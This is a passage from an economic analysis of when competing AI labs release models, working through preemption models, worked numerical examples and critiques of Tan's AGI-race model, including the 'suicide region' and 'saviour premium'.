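If the leader's advantage is large but temporary, the timing of release depends on its average share over the whole value of the market. Suppose the leader gets 80 percent of the first tenth of that value and half of the rest. Its average share is 53 percent, and the first release comes after about 1.3 years, compared with 0.20 years if the 80 percent share were permanent. A lab's share in the first few weeks after a launch is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the threat of preemption should affect the lab.

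The usual sources of first-mover advantage in AI affect the calculation in different ways:

- **Switching costs** fit the model best, because they let the leader keep users who would prefer the follower's system if they were choosing for the first time.
- **Data from users** can improve the leader's system after release. The example rules this out by fixing quality on the release date. If the leader can catch up later, an early release costs it less, and the preemption date moves even earlier.
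- **AI-assisted research** is a reason to develop a capability first, but a reason to release first only if the release brings in money or data that the research needs.

Fast imitation works against all of these, mostly by reducing the leader's share. Suppose the leader still gets 60 percent, but the follower can release a system of quality 0.91 within six months of the leader's release, however early that was. Following becomes more attractive because the follower gets its income sooner, but this delays the preemption date only from 0.72 to 0.86 years, since getting income earlier adds little value at a discount rate of 10 percent. If imitation also cut the leader's share to 55 percent, the date would move to about 1.2 years.

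If the later and better system wins more than half the market, preemption disappears. Dutta and colleagues call this a maturation equilibrium. One firm enters early at the date that suits it best, and the other keeps developing and eventually earns more. Neither tries to preempt the other, because the value of leading peaks before it reaches the value of following. In their example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, because the firms can then serve different customers without a price war. An AI market with many casual users and a few demanding ones might fit this case.

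Other economists have found preemption harder to avoid. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002), a survey of this research, describes a related model in which firms always race to be first if improving quality costs nothing. The second mover has an advantage only when each period of development is expensive enough. Frontier AI development is expensive, but the model doesn't show whether it is expensive enough, because that depends on how much customers would pay for the better system.

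Each lab in the example also knows exactly what the other can do. Hoppe reports that when firms are uncertain about a rival's ability to innovate, the first adoption tends to come later and the leader keeps some of its advantage. A lab that doubts whether its rival has anything to release can risk waiting. The calculated dates are therefore probably too early for labs that know little about each other, even if the leader's share is right.

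### What repeated releases change

AI labs release new models repeatedly, so a lab that loses one race can still lead the next. If each generation of models starts a new contest, an early release may bring only a few months of higher sales, which keeps *a* close to one half. But if users or data carry over from one generation to the next, a lab may be willing to lose money on one release to improve its position for later ones.

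The result depends partly on how the firms compete for customers. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (1994) models firms that can adopt improved versions of a technology many times. When they compete by undercutting each other's prices, one firm makes every adoption, but it has to adopt so early to stay ahead that its profits have a present value of zero. Hoppe notes that other patterns are possible when firms compete by choosing how much to sell, including one in which one firm's adoption prompts the other to adopt.

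Racing doesn't always use up the firms' profits, either. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms can invest several times in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, they invest together at the date best for society. Under a broad range of realistic assumptions, they lose none of their profits to the race, though they may still invest at inefficient times. The investments in this model add capacity, so it may apply better to data centers than to model releases.

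A lab that is ahead might also be able to slow down. Fudenberg (2015), in *Tirole's Industrial Regulation and Organization Legacy in Economics*, describes research races in which progress depends predictably on spending. If firms can see each other's spending almost immediately, a firm with even a slight lead can work at the pace it would choose alone, because it would notice any surge by its rival in time to respond. If firms observe each other only after a delay, or if progress depends on luck, the firm that is behind may overtake the leader, and both firms work hardest when the gap between them is smallest.

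Frontier AI looks more like this second kind of race. A lab may not learn what its rival has achieved until the rival releases it, and by then the rival's surge has already succeeded. A leading lab that slows to the pace it would choose without a rival is therefore relying on an estimate of its lead that could be months out of date.

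## Which lab moves first when their aims differ

Chance decides which of two identical labs leads, but the model predicts the leader when their payoffs differ. In that case, the leader may not have to give up its whole advantage to stay ahead.

Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, study two firms that could each develop the same innovation, after which the other firm may be able to copy it or buy a license. In their model, a firm's standalone incentive is how much more it would earn by innovating than it earns now, and its preemption incentive is how much more it would earn by innovating than if its rival innovated.

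Suppose the innovation costs 100 to develop today, the cost falls by 10 percent a year, and both firms discount at 10 percent. Firm A is established and firm B is small.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Earns now, per year | 8 | 2 |
| Earns if it innovates | 10 | 6 |
| Earns if its rival innovates | 4 | 1 |
| Standalone incentive | 2 | 4 |
| Preemption incentive | 6 | 5 |
| Date it would choose alone | year 23.0 | year 16.1 |
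| Preemption date | year 5.1 | year 6.9 |

As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a firm with no rival waits until the yearly saving from delay falls to its standalone incentive. The saving here is 20 percent of the cost, so B would wait until the cost falls to 20 and A until it falls to 10. B would therefore innovate first if neither firm worried about the other.

With a rival, A stands to lose 6 a year permanently, which has a present value of 60 at a discount rate of 10 percent. A therefore prefers innovating to losing the race once the cost of innovating falls below 60, in year 5.1. B does so once the cost falls below 50, in year 6.9. A can safely wait until just before B would innovate, so it innovates in year 6.9.

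A wins because its preemption incentive is larger, even though the innovation adds less to its profits than to B's. B's preemption incentive determines the date. A keeps a gain of 10, because it pays 50 for something worth 60 to it. If the firms were identical, the race would have eliminated this gain.

### When losing is attractive

Now suppose imitation is easy. A would earn 9.5 a year if B innovated, and B would earn 5.7 if A did. Until about year 30, neither firm would innovate just to stop the other from doing so first, but the date each would choose if only it could innovate is the same as before. B therefore innovates in year 16.1 and A copies it. The standalone incentive determines both the winner and the date, and the innovation arrives nine years later than in the race.

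If firm A is slightly keener to innovate, this can become a waiting game. Suppose A would earn 11 by innovating and 10.5 by copying, so that it would innovate alone in year 19.0. For B, innovating in year 16.1 is worth 4.0 in today's money, on top of its current profits, while waiting three more years to copy A is worth 5.6. A would also rather copy B. Each firm wants the other to pay for the innovation, so both may wait past the date when either would have innovated alone.

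Katz and Shapiro find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. According to Smirnov and Wait's *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players* (2018), the more efficient firm may prefer to free ride on its rival's work.

Licensing can also reduce what a firm loses by losing the race, though perhaps not for the innovations that matter most. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds that equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations but not major ones. Licensing may not slow research, either. In the model in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (Gans and Stern, 2000), a successful newcomer licenses its innovation to the established firm instead of competing with it. When intellectual property rights are weak, the established firm does its own research to get better licensing terms.

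A market can also move between racing and waiting. Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, imagine two coffee shops with the same franchise that compete away each other's profits. If one pays to switch to a different franchise, both become local monopolists, so each would rather the other paid to switch. But if the new franchise becomes profitable enough, each wants to switch first. Because profits change unpredictably, the waiting can always turn into a race before either shop has switched. Labs that seem content to let a rival go first could therefore start racing if the value of leading rises.

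### Market leaders and challengers

Economists in the 1980s disagreed about whether an established firm or a challenger has more reason to innovate first. Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that an established monopolist does. They modeled the race for a patent as an auction won by the firm that spends the most on research.

Suppose the monopoly is worth 100, but each firm would earn 40 if a challenger got the patent. The challenger will bid up to 40. The monopolist would lose 60 if the challenger got the patent, so it outbids the challenger and keeps its monopoly. It has more at stake because competition would reduce the firms' combined profits from 100 to 80. Gilbert (2006) calls this the efficiency effect in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research.

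The argument depends on the patent being the only way into the market. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) considers several patents, any one of which would let the challenger in. With two such patents, the monopolist would have to bid 40 for each, or 80 in total, to protect profits of 60, so it gives up. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to AI, because a leading lab can't buy up every way of building a competitive model.

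Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the winner could sell the patent. A challenger that is better at research would then always win, because it could sell the patent to the monopolist for as much as the monopolist would save by winning it. Vickers replies that competition authorities would probably block such a sale.

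*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) reaches the opposite conclusion from Gilbert and Newbery by assuming that research spending makes a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The established firm earns money from its old product until someone makes the discovery, so it has less reason to hurry.

For example, suppose an innovation is worth 100 to whoever makes it and makes the old product worthless. The established firm earns 5 a year from the old product until the discovery, both firms discount at 10 percent, and research that produces a discovery at a rate of x per year costs 500x² a year. In equilibrium, being in the race is worth 38 to the established firm and 20 to the challenger. The established firm would therefore gain 62 by making the discovery immediately, and the challenger would gain 80. The established firm chooses a discovery rate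 of 6.2 percent a year and the challenger 8.0 percent, so the challenger wins about 56 percent of the time.

Uncertainty is only part of the reason the two models disagree. Vickers points out that Gilbert and Newbery in effect let the established firm commit to its spending first, while Reinganum has both firms choose at once. Gilbert and Newbery themselves gave an example in which both firms choose at once, research involves no uncertainty, and the challenger is more likely to win. The size of the innovation also matters. Gilbert reports that even when discovery is uncertain, an established firm can invest more than twice as much as a challenger if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one.

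A lab with large revenues from its current model may therefore be slow to replace it, but only if those revenues would otherwise last. If a rival is about to release a better model, the lab will lose them anyway and has little reason to delay.

### A safety-focused lab against a commercial one

Harm from a lab's own release can slow it down in much the same way as profits from an old product, because it is a cost of acting. Suppose one of the two labs in the release example is commercial and the other is safety-focused. The leader still gets 60 percent of the market. The safety-focused lab subtracts the harm its own release does, with a weight of w = 1, but ignores harm from its rival's release. If it leads after t years, its payoff in today's money is

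exp(−0.1t) × [0.6q − (1 − q)²],

and if it follows, 0.4 replaces 0.6. The harm doesn't shrink with its market share.

As a follower, the safety-focused lab would release after 2.68 years and get a payoff of 0.281. If it led at the commercial lab's preemption date of 0.72 years, it would get only 0.066, because a system of quality 0.51 does so much harm. The safety-focused lab's own preemption date is 1.17 years, when quality is 0.69 and leading becomes as good as following.

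The commercial lab is willing to lead from 0.72 years onward, but leading becomes more valuable to it until 2.40 years, so it prefers to wait. It can wait safely until 1.17 years, because the safety-focused lab would rather follow before then. After that, the safety-focused lab would release first if it could, leaving the commercial lab with the follower's value of 0.286. The commercial lab therefore releases just before 1.17 years and gets 0.368.

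Replacing one of two commercial labs with a safety-focused one delays the first release by more than five months and cuts the harm from that release from 0.24 to 0.10. The safety-focused lab does this without releasing anything or making an agreement. The remaining commercial lab's payoff also rises by 29 percent, because it sells a better product and still keeps the leader's share.

The more weight the safety-focused lab gives to harm, the longer its rival can wait:

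| Safety-focused lab's weight on harm (w) | First release, in years | Quality | Harm | Commercial lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.414 |
| 20 | 2.28 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.429 |

When the weight is above about 26, the safety-focused lab poses no threat of preemption before 2.40 years, and the commercial lab releases at the same time as it would without a rival.

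If both labs had a weight of 1, the first release would still come at 1.17 years. The lab that is less eager to lead sets the date, so making the other one more careful as well doesn't delay it further. But a second commercial lab would undo most of the benefit, because the two commercial labs would have to worry about each other and neither could safely wait until 1.17 years. With several labs at the frontier, one safety-focused lab may therefore have much less effect than in the two-lab example.

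The commercial lab also has to know how careful its rival is. If it thinks the weight is 2 when the weight is really 1, it plans to release at 1.37 years, loses the lead, and gets 0.286 instead of 0.368. If it releases after one year, it still gets 0.343. It loses more than three times as much by waiting too long as by releasing two months early, so a commercial lab that is unsure about its rival will probably release sooner than the model predicts.

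The first release date can jump when a rival becomes more careful. Smirnov and Wait consider firms that can enter a market early with an inferior technology or later with a better one. Suppose the commercial lab also has a limited product ready now, and releasing it instead of the new system would be worth 0.38. With no rival, the lab would wait until 2.40 years and get 0.429. With a rival whose weight on harm is 1, it can get at most 0.368 by waiting, so it releases the limited product immediately. If the rival's weight were 2, waiting would be worth 0.390, so the lab would wait and the first release would come at 1.37 years.

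Smirnov and Wait call an early release of this kind blocking entry. In their model, it happens only when the firms differ, and it can put the less efficient technology on the market. They warn that a subsidy or tax break can then make entry earlier or later.

### If the safety-focused lab is ahead

If the safety-focused lab started earlier, so that its system is always some months more mature than its rival's, its preemption date moves forward by the length of the head start.

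| Head start | Lab that releases first | First release, in years | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Commercial | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 3 months | Commercial | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 5 months | Commercial | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 6 months | Safety-focused | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 12 months | Safety-focused | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

A short head start for the safety-focused lab makes the outcome worse, because the lab becomes a threat sooner and the commercial lab responds by releasing a cruder system earlier. Once the head start is longer than about five and a half months, the safety-focused lab releases first. It waits until just before 0.72 years, when its rival would otherwise release. Because of the head start, its system has had longer to mature than that early date suggests.

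*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in research races without uncertainty, a slight lead can be enough to preempt a rival. Vickers shows that the lead required depends on how much each firm values winning, how patient it is, how good it is at research and how far it is from the finish. Here the safety-focused lab values an early lead less, so it needs to be several months ahead to compensate.

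A head start may not last. In one model that Gilbert describes, a firm with more accumulated research can slow its work, while the firm behind spends more to catch up. If a safety-focused lab's lead shrank from six months to five, a rival would release a crude system first, whereas with the six-month lead the lab would have released a fairly mature one first.

### If customers pay for safety

Customers who value safety can increase the pressure to release early, depending on what they pay for. Suppose they pay the safety-focused lab 25 percent more for a system of any given quality, whether that lab leads or follows. Revenue then matters more to the lab relative to harm, so its preemption date moves from 1.17 years to 1.11, and the commercial lab has to release earlier. A larger premium would bring the date earlier still, but never earlier than 0.72 years, so it would not make the safety-focused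 lab the leader.

If customers instead reward the safety-focused lab for waiting, the first release comes later. Suppose that lab would keep 45 percent of the market as a follower because some customers wait for its system. It then loses less by releasing second, so its preemption date is delayed to 1.30 years. The commercial lab still releases first and takes 55 percent of the market.

Customers could also penalize any lab for an unsafe release. If each lab's revenue fell by the amount of harm its system did, the commercial lab would act as if it put a weight of 1 on harm, and the safety-focused lab as if it put a weight of 2. The first release would then come at 1.37 years. These customers are probably the most useful of the three kinds for safety, because they also reduce the harm a commercial lab is willing to do when it has no rival. But they must be able to tell which systems are unsafe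 before they buy.

### If the safety-focused lab never preempts

In the original example, with no head start and no special customers, the safety-focused lab never releases first. But the commercial lab still hurries, because the safety-focused lab would release after 1.17 years if it could.

In this model, the safety-focused lab's willingness to preempt makes the first release more dangerous and brings that lab no benefit. If the commercial lab knew that its rival would never go first, it could wait until 2.40 years, the date it prefers, and the harm from the first release would fall from 0.10 to less than 0.01. The safety-focused lab would still follow at 2.68 years and get the same payoff, 0.281.

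The safety-focused lab would have difficulty convincing the commercial lab that it will keep a pledge not to go first, because it would have a reason to break the pledge. If the commercial lab waits, the safety-focused lab could release just before 2.40 years and get 0.42 instead of 0.28, even after subtracting the harm it does.

Apart from any gain in market share, going first would let the safety-focused lab reduce the harm from its rival's release. The commercial lab's system does about 12 times as much harm when the lab releases first, at 1.17 years, as when it releases second, at 2.40 years. The example leaves this benefit out because its safety-focused lab counts only the harm from its own release, but a lab that cares about the public would probably mind the harm its rival causes too.

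## When a disaster caused by either lab harms both

Suppose the safety-focused lab in the release example now gives the harm from each release a weight of 1. The leader still gets 60 percent of the market, and the commercial lab still considers only its own earnings.

Write h(t) for the harm, in today's money, from a first release after t years. If the safety-focused lab leads, it causes h(t) itself, and the commercial lab follows at 2.40 years and does a further 0.0065 of harm. If the commercial lab leads at the same date, its system is equally immature and also causes h(t). The safety-focused lab then follows at 2.68 years, which is worth 0.281 to it after subtracting the harm its own system does. Leading and following are equally good when

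0.6 × V(t) − h(t) − 0.0065 = 0.281 − h(t),

where V(t) is again the value today of a release before dividing the market. The harm from the first release appears on both sides and drops out. V(t) then has to be 0.48, which it reaches after 0.73 years.

When the safety-focused lab counted only its own harm, its preemption date was 1.17 years. Now that it counts more of the harm, its date is only about three days later than the commercial lab's. As a result, the commercial lab still leads but has to release just before 0.73 years, and the harm from that first release more than doubles, from 0.10 to 0.23.

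A larger weight on harm doesn't help much, unless it is very large:

| Safety-focused lab's weight on harm (w) | First release if it counts only its own harm | First release if it counts both labs' harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 years | 0.73 years |
| 2 | 1.37 years | 0.74 years |
| 5 | 1.70 years | 0.80 years |
| 20 | 2.28 years | 1.38 years |

The weight w still has some effect because the harm from the second release doesn't cancel. With w = 20, the safety-focused lab would do less than a tenth as much harm by following as the commercial lab would, so the safety-focused lab has a reason to let the commercial lab lead.

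### How the disaster drops out of Tan's model

Tan builds a general model around this cancellation. It has two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all the cognitive work people do. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the payoffs can describe two labs as well. The letters are:

- V is the prize, the total value of a safe system. (It replaces the V(t) of the release example.)
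- S is the follower's share of the prize.
- π is the probability that the system is safe.
- D is the cost of a disaster to each lab.
- I is what the leader spends on deployment.

The leader's payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The follower bears the full cost of a disaster even though it deployed nothing. When a lab compares the two payoffs, the term (1 − π)D therefore cancels, and the lab would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds

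I / [(1 − 2S)π].

D isn't in this preemption threshold, so a worse disaster doesn't make either lab wait for a larger prize. D does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader breaks even when the prize is

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Suppose deployment costs 10, a disaster would cost each lab 50, the system is 90 percent likely to be safe, and the follower gets none of the prize. The preemption threshold is then a prize of 11.1, and the break-even threshold is 16.7. If the prize is 14, the leader expects to lose 2.4 and the follower 5. Each lab would therefore deploy at an expected loss to avoid the larger loss from following. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

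Even a lab that waits for the prize to reach 16.7 deploys too early for the two labs together. They lose 100 in total if a disaster happens, so their combined payoff is negative until the prize reaches 22.2. Tan's calculation leaves out damage to anyone else, which would raise that figure further.

### When the range exists

The range exists if the preemption threshold is below the break-even threshold. Multiplying both by π, this requires

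I/(1 − 2S) < [I + (1 − π)D]/(1 − S).

If S is below one half, multiplying out gives IS < (1 − 2S)(1 − π)D, or

D > IS / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)].

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the same condition. Tan's May 2026 version gives a different one, D > [πV(1 − 2S) − I]/(1 − π). This can't be right, because it depends on the current prize and neither threshold does. When the follower gets nothing, Tan's inequality tests whether a particular prize is below the break-even threshold, not whether the range exists.

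Tan's Proposition 3, that the range widens as D grows, also contains a sign error. It defines the width as the preemption threshold minus the break-even threshold, but this difference is negative and falls as D rises. Reversing the subtraction gives a width that grows by (1 − π)/[(1 − S)π] for each unit of D, so the conclusion holds. In the example, the range widens by 1 for every 9 additional units of damage.

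If the follower gets nothing, any expected damage is enough to create the range, as Kapelko points out. If the follower gets 20 percent of the prize, the range exists only if a disaster does each lab more than 33 in damage, and at 25 percent the damage must exceed 50. In the example, giving the follower 25 percent would therefore stop the labs from deploying at a loss, which is why Tan proposes sharing the prize as well as making the leader liable for an unsafe deployment.

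The cancellation applies to the size of a disaster, but its probability still matters. An unsafe system earns nothing, so a lower π makes leading less attractive. If the labs learned that their systems were only 60 percent likely to be safe, the preemption threshold would rise from 11.1 to 16.7. (The break-even threshold would rise to 50, so the range would be much wider.)

This weakens one of Tan's conclusions. Tan argues that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms everyone, won't slow the race by itself because it only raises people's estimates of D. But an accident would probably also convince labs that their systems are less safe than they had thought, which in Tan's model would make them wait for a larger prize.

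### The saviour premium

So far both labs have had equally safe systems. Now suppose one lab believes its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent, with everything else unchanged. If it leads, it expects disaster damage of 5, and if it follows, it expects 10. The difference of 5 is the saviour premium, D(π_self − π_rival). The lab would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds

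[I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self.

The preemption threshold here is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, which is half the ordinary threshold. With a prize of that size, the lab expects to lose 10 whether it leads or follows.

Suppose its rival is a commercial lab that actually has a system with 80 percent safety and ignores D. The rival deploys once its expected share of the prize covers the cost of 10.

| Threshold | Prize required |
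|---|---|
| Safety-focused lab breaks even | 16.7 |
| Commercial lab would rather lead | 12.5 |
| Safety-focused lab would rather lead, without the premium | 11.1 |
| Safety-focused lab would rather lead, with the premium | 5.6 |

If the prize is growing, the safety-focused lab has no reason to deploy at 5.6, because its rival won't move until 12.5. It can wait until just before then, when its expected loss is 3.75 if it leads and 10 if it follows. Deployment happens at almost the same time as it would without the safety-focused lab, and if that lab is right about its own safety, the chance of disaster is 10 percent instead of 20. The premium doesn't affect the date here, because the ordinary threshold of 11.1 is also below 12.5, so the lab would have led without the premium.

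The release example gives a similar result. Suppose the safety-focused lab's system does half as much harm as the commercial lab's would at the same stage. At every date, the safety-focused lab would rather lead than have its rival lead. The commercial lab would release at 0.72 years, so the safety-focused lab waits until just before then to release, and causes harm of 0.12 instead of the 0.24 its rival would have caused.

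The outcome is much worse if each lab believes that its own system is 90 percent safe and the other's 80 percent. Each is then ready to deploy at a prize of 5.6 and knows that the other is too, so neither can wait for 12.5. Two labs that both want to prevent a disaster therefore deploy for less than half the prize that two commercial labs would have required, and each expects to lose 10 by doing so. Because the prize grows over time, they also deploy earlier, after less safety research.

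At most one lab can be right that it is the safer one. If Tan reads the lab heads' public statements correctly, this second case may describe real labs better than the first.

The premium also gives an odd result when D is large. With D = 100, the threshold falls to zero, so the lab would spend 10 to deploy a system with no value, just to keep its rival from deploying. This makes sense only if deploying first stops the rival from ever deploying, as in Tan's model, where the game ends with the first deployment.

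### The unilateralist's curse

Tan describes the premium as a version of the unilateralist's curse. The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which describes a group of people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. All want what is best for everyone, but each must estimate the action's value and may get it wrong. If each acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the most optimistic person decides for the group.

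Suppose an action has a true value of −1 and each person's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would mistakenly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With two people the chance that at least one goes ahead is 29 percent, and with four it is about 50 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, while Tan's labs disagree about who should take it. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies more directly to whether anyone should deploy AGI at all. But the two problems share a selection effect, because the lab most eager to go first is likely to be the one that most overestimates its own safety.

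One of their remedies may therefore apply to labs too. They suggest that each person estimate the action's value as if they were the most optimistic member of the group. If true values vary as much as the errors do, a person in a group of two should act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and in a group of four only when it exceeds 1. A lab could discount its estimate of its own safety advantage in the same way, especially after learning that its rival claims the same advantage. A majority vote, another of their remedies, wouldn't help two labs that each voted for themselves.

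### When hurrying erodes the safety advantage

The calculations above hold each lab's safety fixed, but a lab that hurries has less time to make its system safe. In Tan's model, the probability of safety after τ years of research is

π = 1 − exp(−λτ),

where λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress. Suppose the safer lab would reach 90 percent after a year and its rival 80 percent. The safer lab's system would be only 80 percent safe after 8.4 months and 68 percent safe after six. If it releases more than about three and a half months early to beat a rival that would have waited the full year, it makes a disaster more likely.

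If the rival would also have released after six months, its system would have been only 55 percent safe, so the safer lab still reduces the risk by going first. The premium therefore depends on when the rival would have released, which the lab may not know. A lab that releases early because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to release could do more damage than the rival would have done.

Losing some of its safety advantage also makes the lab less eager to lead. In the earlier example, if hurrying reduces its safety from 90 to 85 percent while its rival's stays at 80, the premium falls from 5 to 2.5 and the threshold rises from 5.6 to 8.8. At 80 percent, the premium is zero and the threshold is 12.5, the same as the commercial lab's. At 75 percent, the premium is negative, and the lab would rather let its rival lead unless the prize exceeds 16.7.

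A lab can also go faster by moving people and compute from safety to capabilities. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018) works out when this is worthwhile for a lab that cares about the outcome whoever wins. The lab should do it only if

(proportional fall in own safety) / (proportional rise in chance of winning) < (proportional loss if the rival wins).

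Suppose the lab's system is 90 percent safe, its rival's is 80 percent safe, and the lab is equally happy with a safe system from either. A win by the rival is then worth 11 percent less to the lab than its own win (1 − 0.8/0.9). To justify making its own system 1 percent less safe, the lab has to raise its chance of winning by more than 9 percent, for example from 50 percent to 54.5. If it thinks a safe system in its rival's hands would be worth only half as much, a 1.8 percent increase is enough. A lab may therefore be reducing safety mostly because it dislikes its rival's aims, even if it cites its rival's poor safety.

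The post also considers a reckless rival that is likely to win. By copying its rival's allocation completely, the lab would raise its chance of winning to 50 percent but lose its whole safety advantage. A commenter found an error in the post's solution. If safety and the chance of winning both change linearly as the lab shifts its allocation, the corrected answer is that the lab should speed up only if its chance of winning is below 25 percent, and only until it reaches 25 percent. For example, a lab with a 10 percent chance should give up three eighths of its safety advantage. Its expected contribution to safety, which is its chance of winning times its remaining advantage, then rises from 0.10 to 0.16 of the full advantage. Copying the rival completely would reduce that contribution to zero, because the lab's system would be as dangerous as its rival's.

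Subsidizing the more careful lab can backfire for related reasons. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, when a disaster would harm all of them. They call a lab safety-conscious if it believes safety is hard to achieve, which is almost the opposite of the confidence behind Tan's premium. They find that subsidizing compute for a lab that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidizing one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy to any single lab reduces the risk, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. With a smaller subsidy, the lab is still in a race and can spend much of the extra compute on performance.

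### If the rival might not deploy

The disaster term cancels only if the rival will deploy when the lab doesn't. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how much this condition matters. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated program. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

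Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 30 percent and c is 30. If its rival accelerates, a country gets 30 by accelerating and 14 by holding back. It pays the shared cost c either way, so c doesn't affect its choice, as in Tan's model. If its rival holds back, the country gets 46 by accelerating and 60 by holding back, and c matters because the country can avoid it. Both countries holding back is an equilibrium whenever c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here, but both accelerating is also an equilibrium.

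Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race begins, but that once it has begun, each side should expect the other to accelerate. The second claim is an assumption about rivals' expectations and doesn't follow from the payoffs alone.

Preemption can give a lab a reason to deploy at a loss. Suppose the two labs with equally safe systems both expect the prize to grow past 16.7, the level at which deployment breaks even. Each lab then expects the other to deploy at that point, and would do better to deploy slightly earlier, at almost no loss, than to follow and lose 5. Each keeps moving ahead of the other until the prize at deployment is only 11.1, as the firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model move from year 15 to year 7.2.

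Progress in safety can start the same process. If the prize stays at 15 and both systems become safer at a rate that makes them 90 percent safe after a year, deployment becomes worthwhile after about 13 months, when the chance of a disaster is 8 percent. Undercutting brings deployment forward to less than six months, when the chance of a disaster is one in three.

But if the prize will never exceed 15 and safety will never exceed 90 percent, the expected gain from deploying never covers the expected harm. Both labs can then wait forever and get zero, and neither gains by deploying first. They could still race if each expected the other to deploy, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to wait. If one lab were a commercial rival that ignores D, they could not both wait, because the rival deploys at 12.5 regardless.

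Competitors also sometimes hold back in other models with shared risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough shared risk rules out racing forever.

In the release example, the expectation of a race lowers the safety-focused lab's payoff. When the commercial lab releases just before 0.73 years, that payoff is 0.063, after subtracting the harm from both releases. If the commercial lab waited until 2.40 years, as it would prefer, the payoff would be 0.275.

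### If the follower can limit the damage

Tan also assumes that a disaster harms the follower exactly as much as the leader. Suppose instead that the follower uses its time to prepare and suffers only 60 percent of the leader's loss. With the original numbers, leading now carries an extra expected loss of 2, and the preemption threshold rises from 11.1 to 13.3. If the leader's loss from a disaster is 200 instead of 50, the threshold becomes 20. The size of the disaster affects the decision again, and a worse one makes the labs wait longer.

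If the follower escapes all the damage, the preemption threshold equals the break-even threshold of 16.7 and nobody deploys at a loss. Tan describes a nuclear standoff this way, in which a state that doesn't strike first survives as long as its rival doesn't strike. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (2026) argues that this kind of deterrence fails for AGI because Washington and Beijing each fear losing the race more than an unsafe system.

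How well a follower can protect itself probably depends on the type of disaster. A lab or a government might prepare for a wave of cyberattacks by another lab's system, but preparation may do little against a system that nobody can control. The leader could also be better protected than the follower, since it knows its own system best. If the harm were 30 to the leader and 50 to the follower, the preemption threshold would fall to 8.9.

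The follower also has to decide whether to deploy its own system. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, every lab can cause a disaster, including those that lose the race. Suppose a rival will eventually release a system with an 80 percent chance of being safe, regardless of what others do. A lab whose system has a 90 percent chance of being safe can't prevent the rival's risk by going first. If the risks are independent and the delay doesn't make the second system safer, the chance that both systems are safe is 72 percent in either order, so the saviour premium disappears.

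By contrast, a lab that has lost the race can still reduce the shared risk by withholding its own system. With two systems that are each 90 percent safe, this lowers the chance of a disaster from 19 percent to 10 percent. If the lab loses 50 in a disaster, holding back reduces its expected loss by 4.5, and the reduction grows with the size of the disaster. In the discussion beneath *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that if a losing lab's system can also cause a catastrophe and the risk is high enough, the only equilibrium is for both sides to hold back.

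## Waiting to learn from a rival's release

In the examples so far, a follower learns nothing about its own system from the leader's release. But if two labs build similar systems, the first release also tests the second system. The lab that waits learns the result without being liable if the release causes a disaster.

Suppose a lab's system and its rival's each have a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and the two risks have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that the lab's system is unsafe falls to 5 percent if the rival's system proves safe and rises to 55 percent if the rival's system causes a catastrophe.

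Hoppe describes models in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals the technology's quality to the others. Each firm then wants another to go first, and in one of these models there is a chance that no firm ever adopts. AI labs may face this incentive to wait and the threat of preemption at the same time. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022) combine the two in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* and find that the first mover has the advantage early on and the second mover has it later.

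### Two labs with related risks

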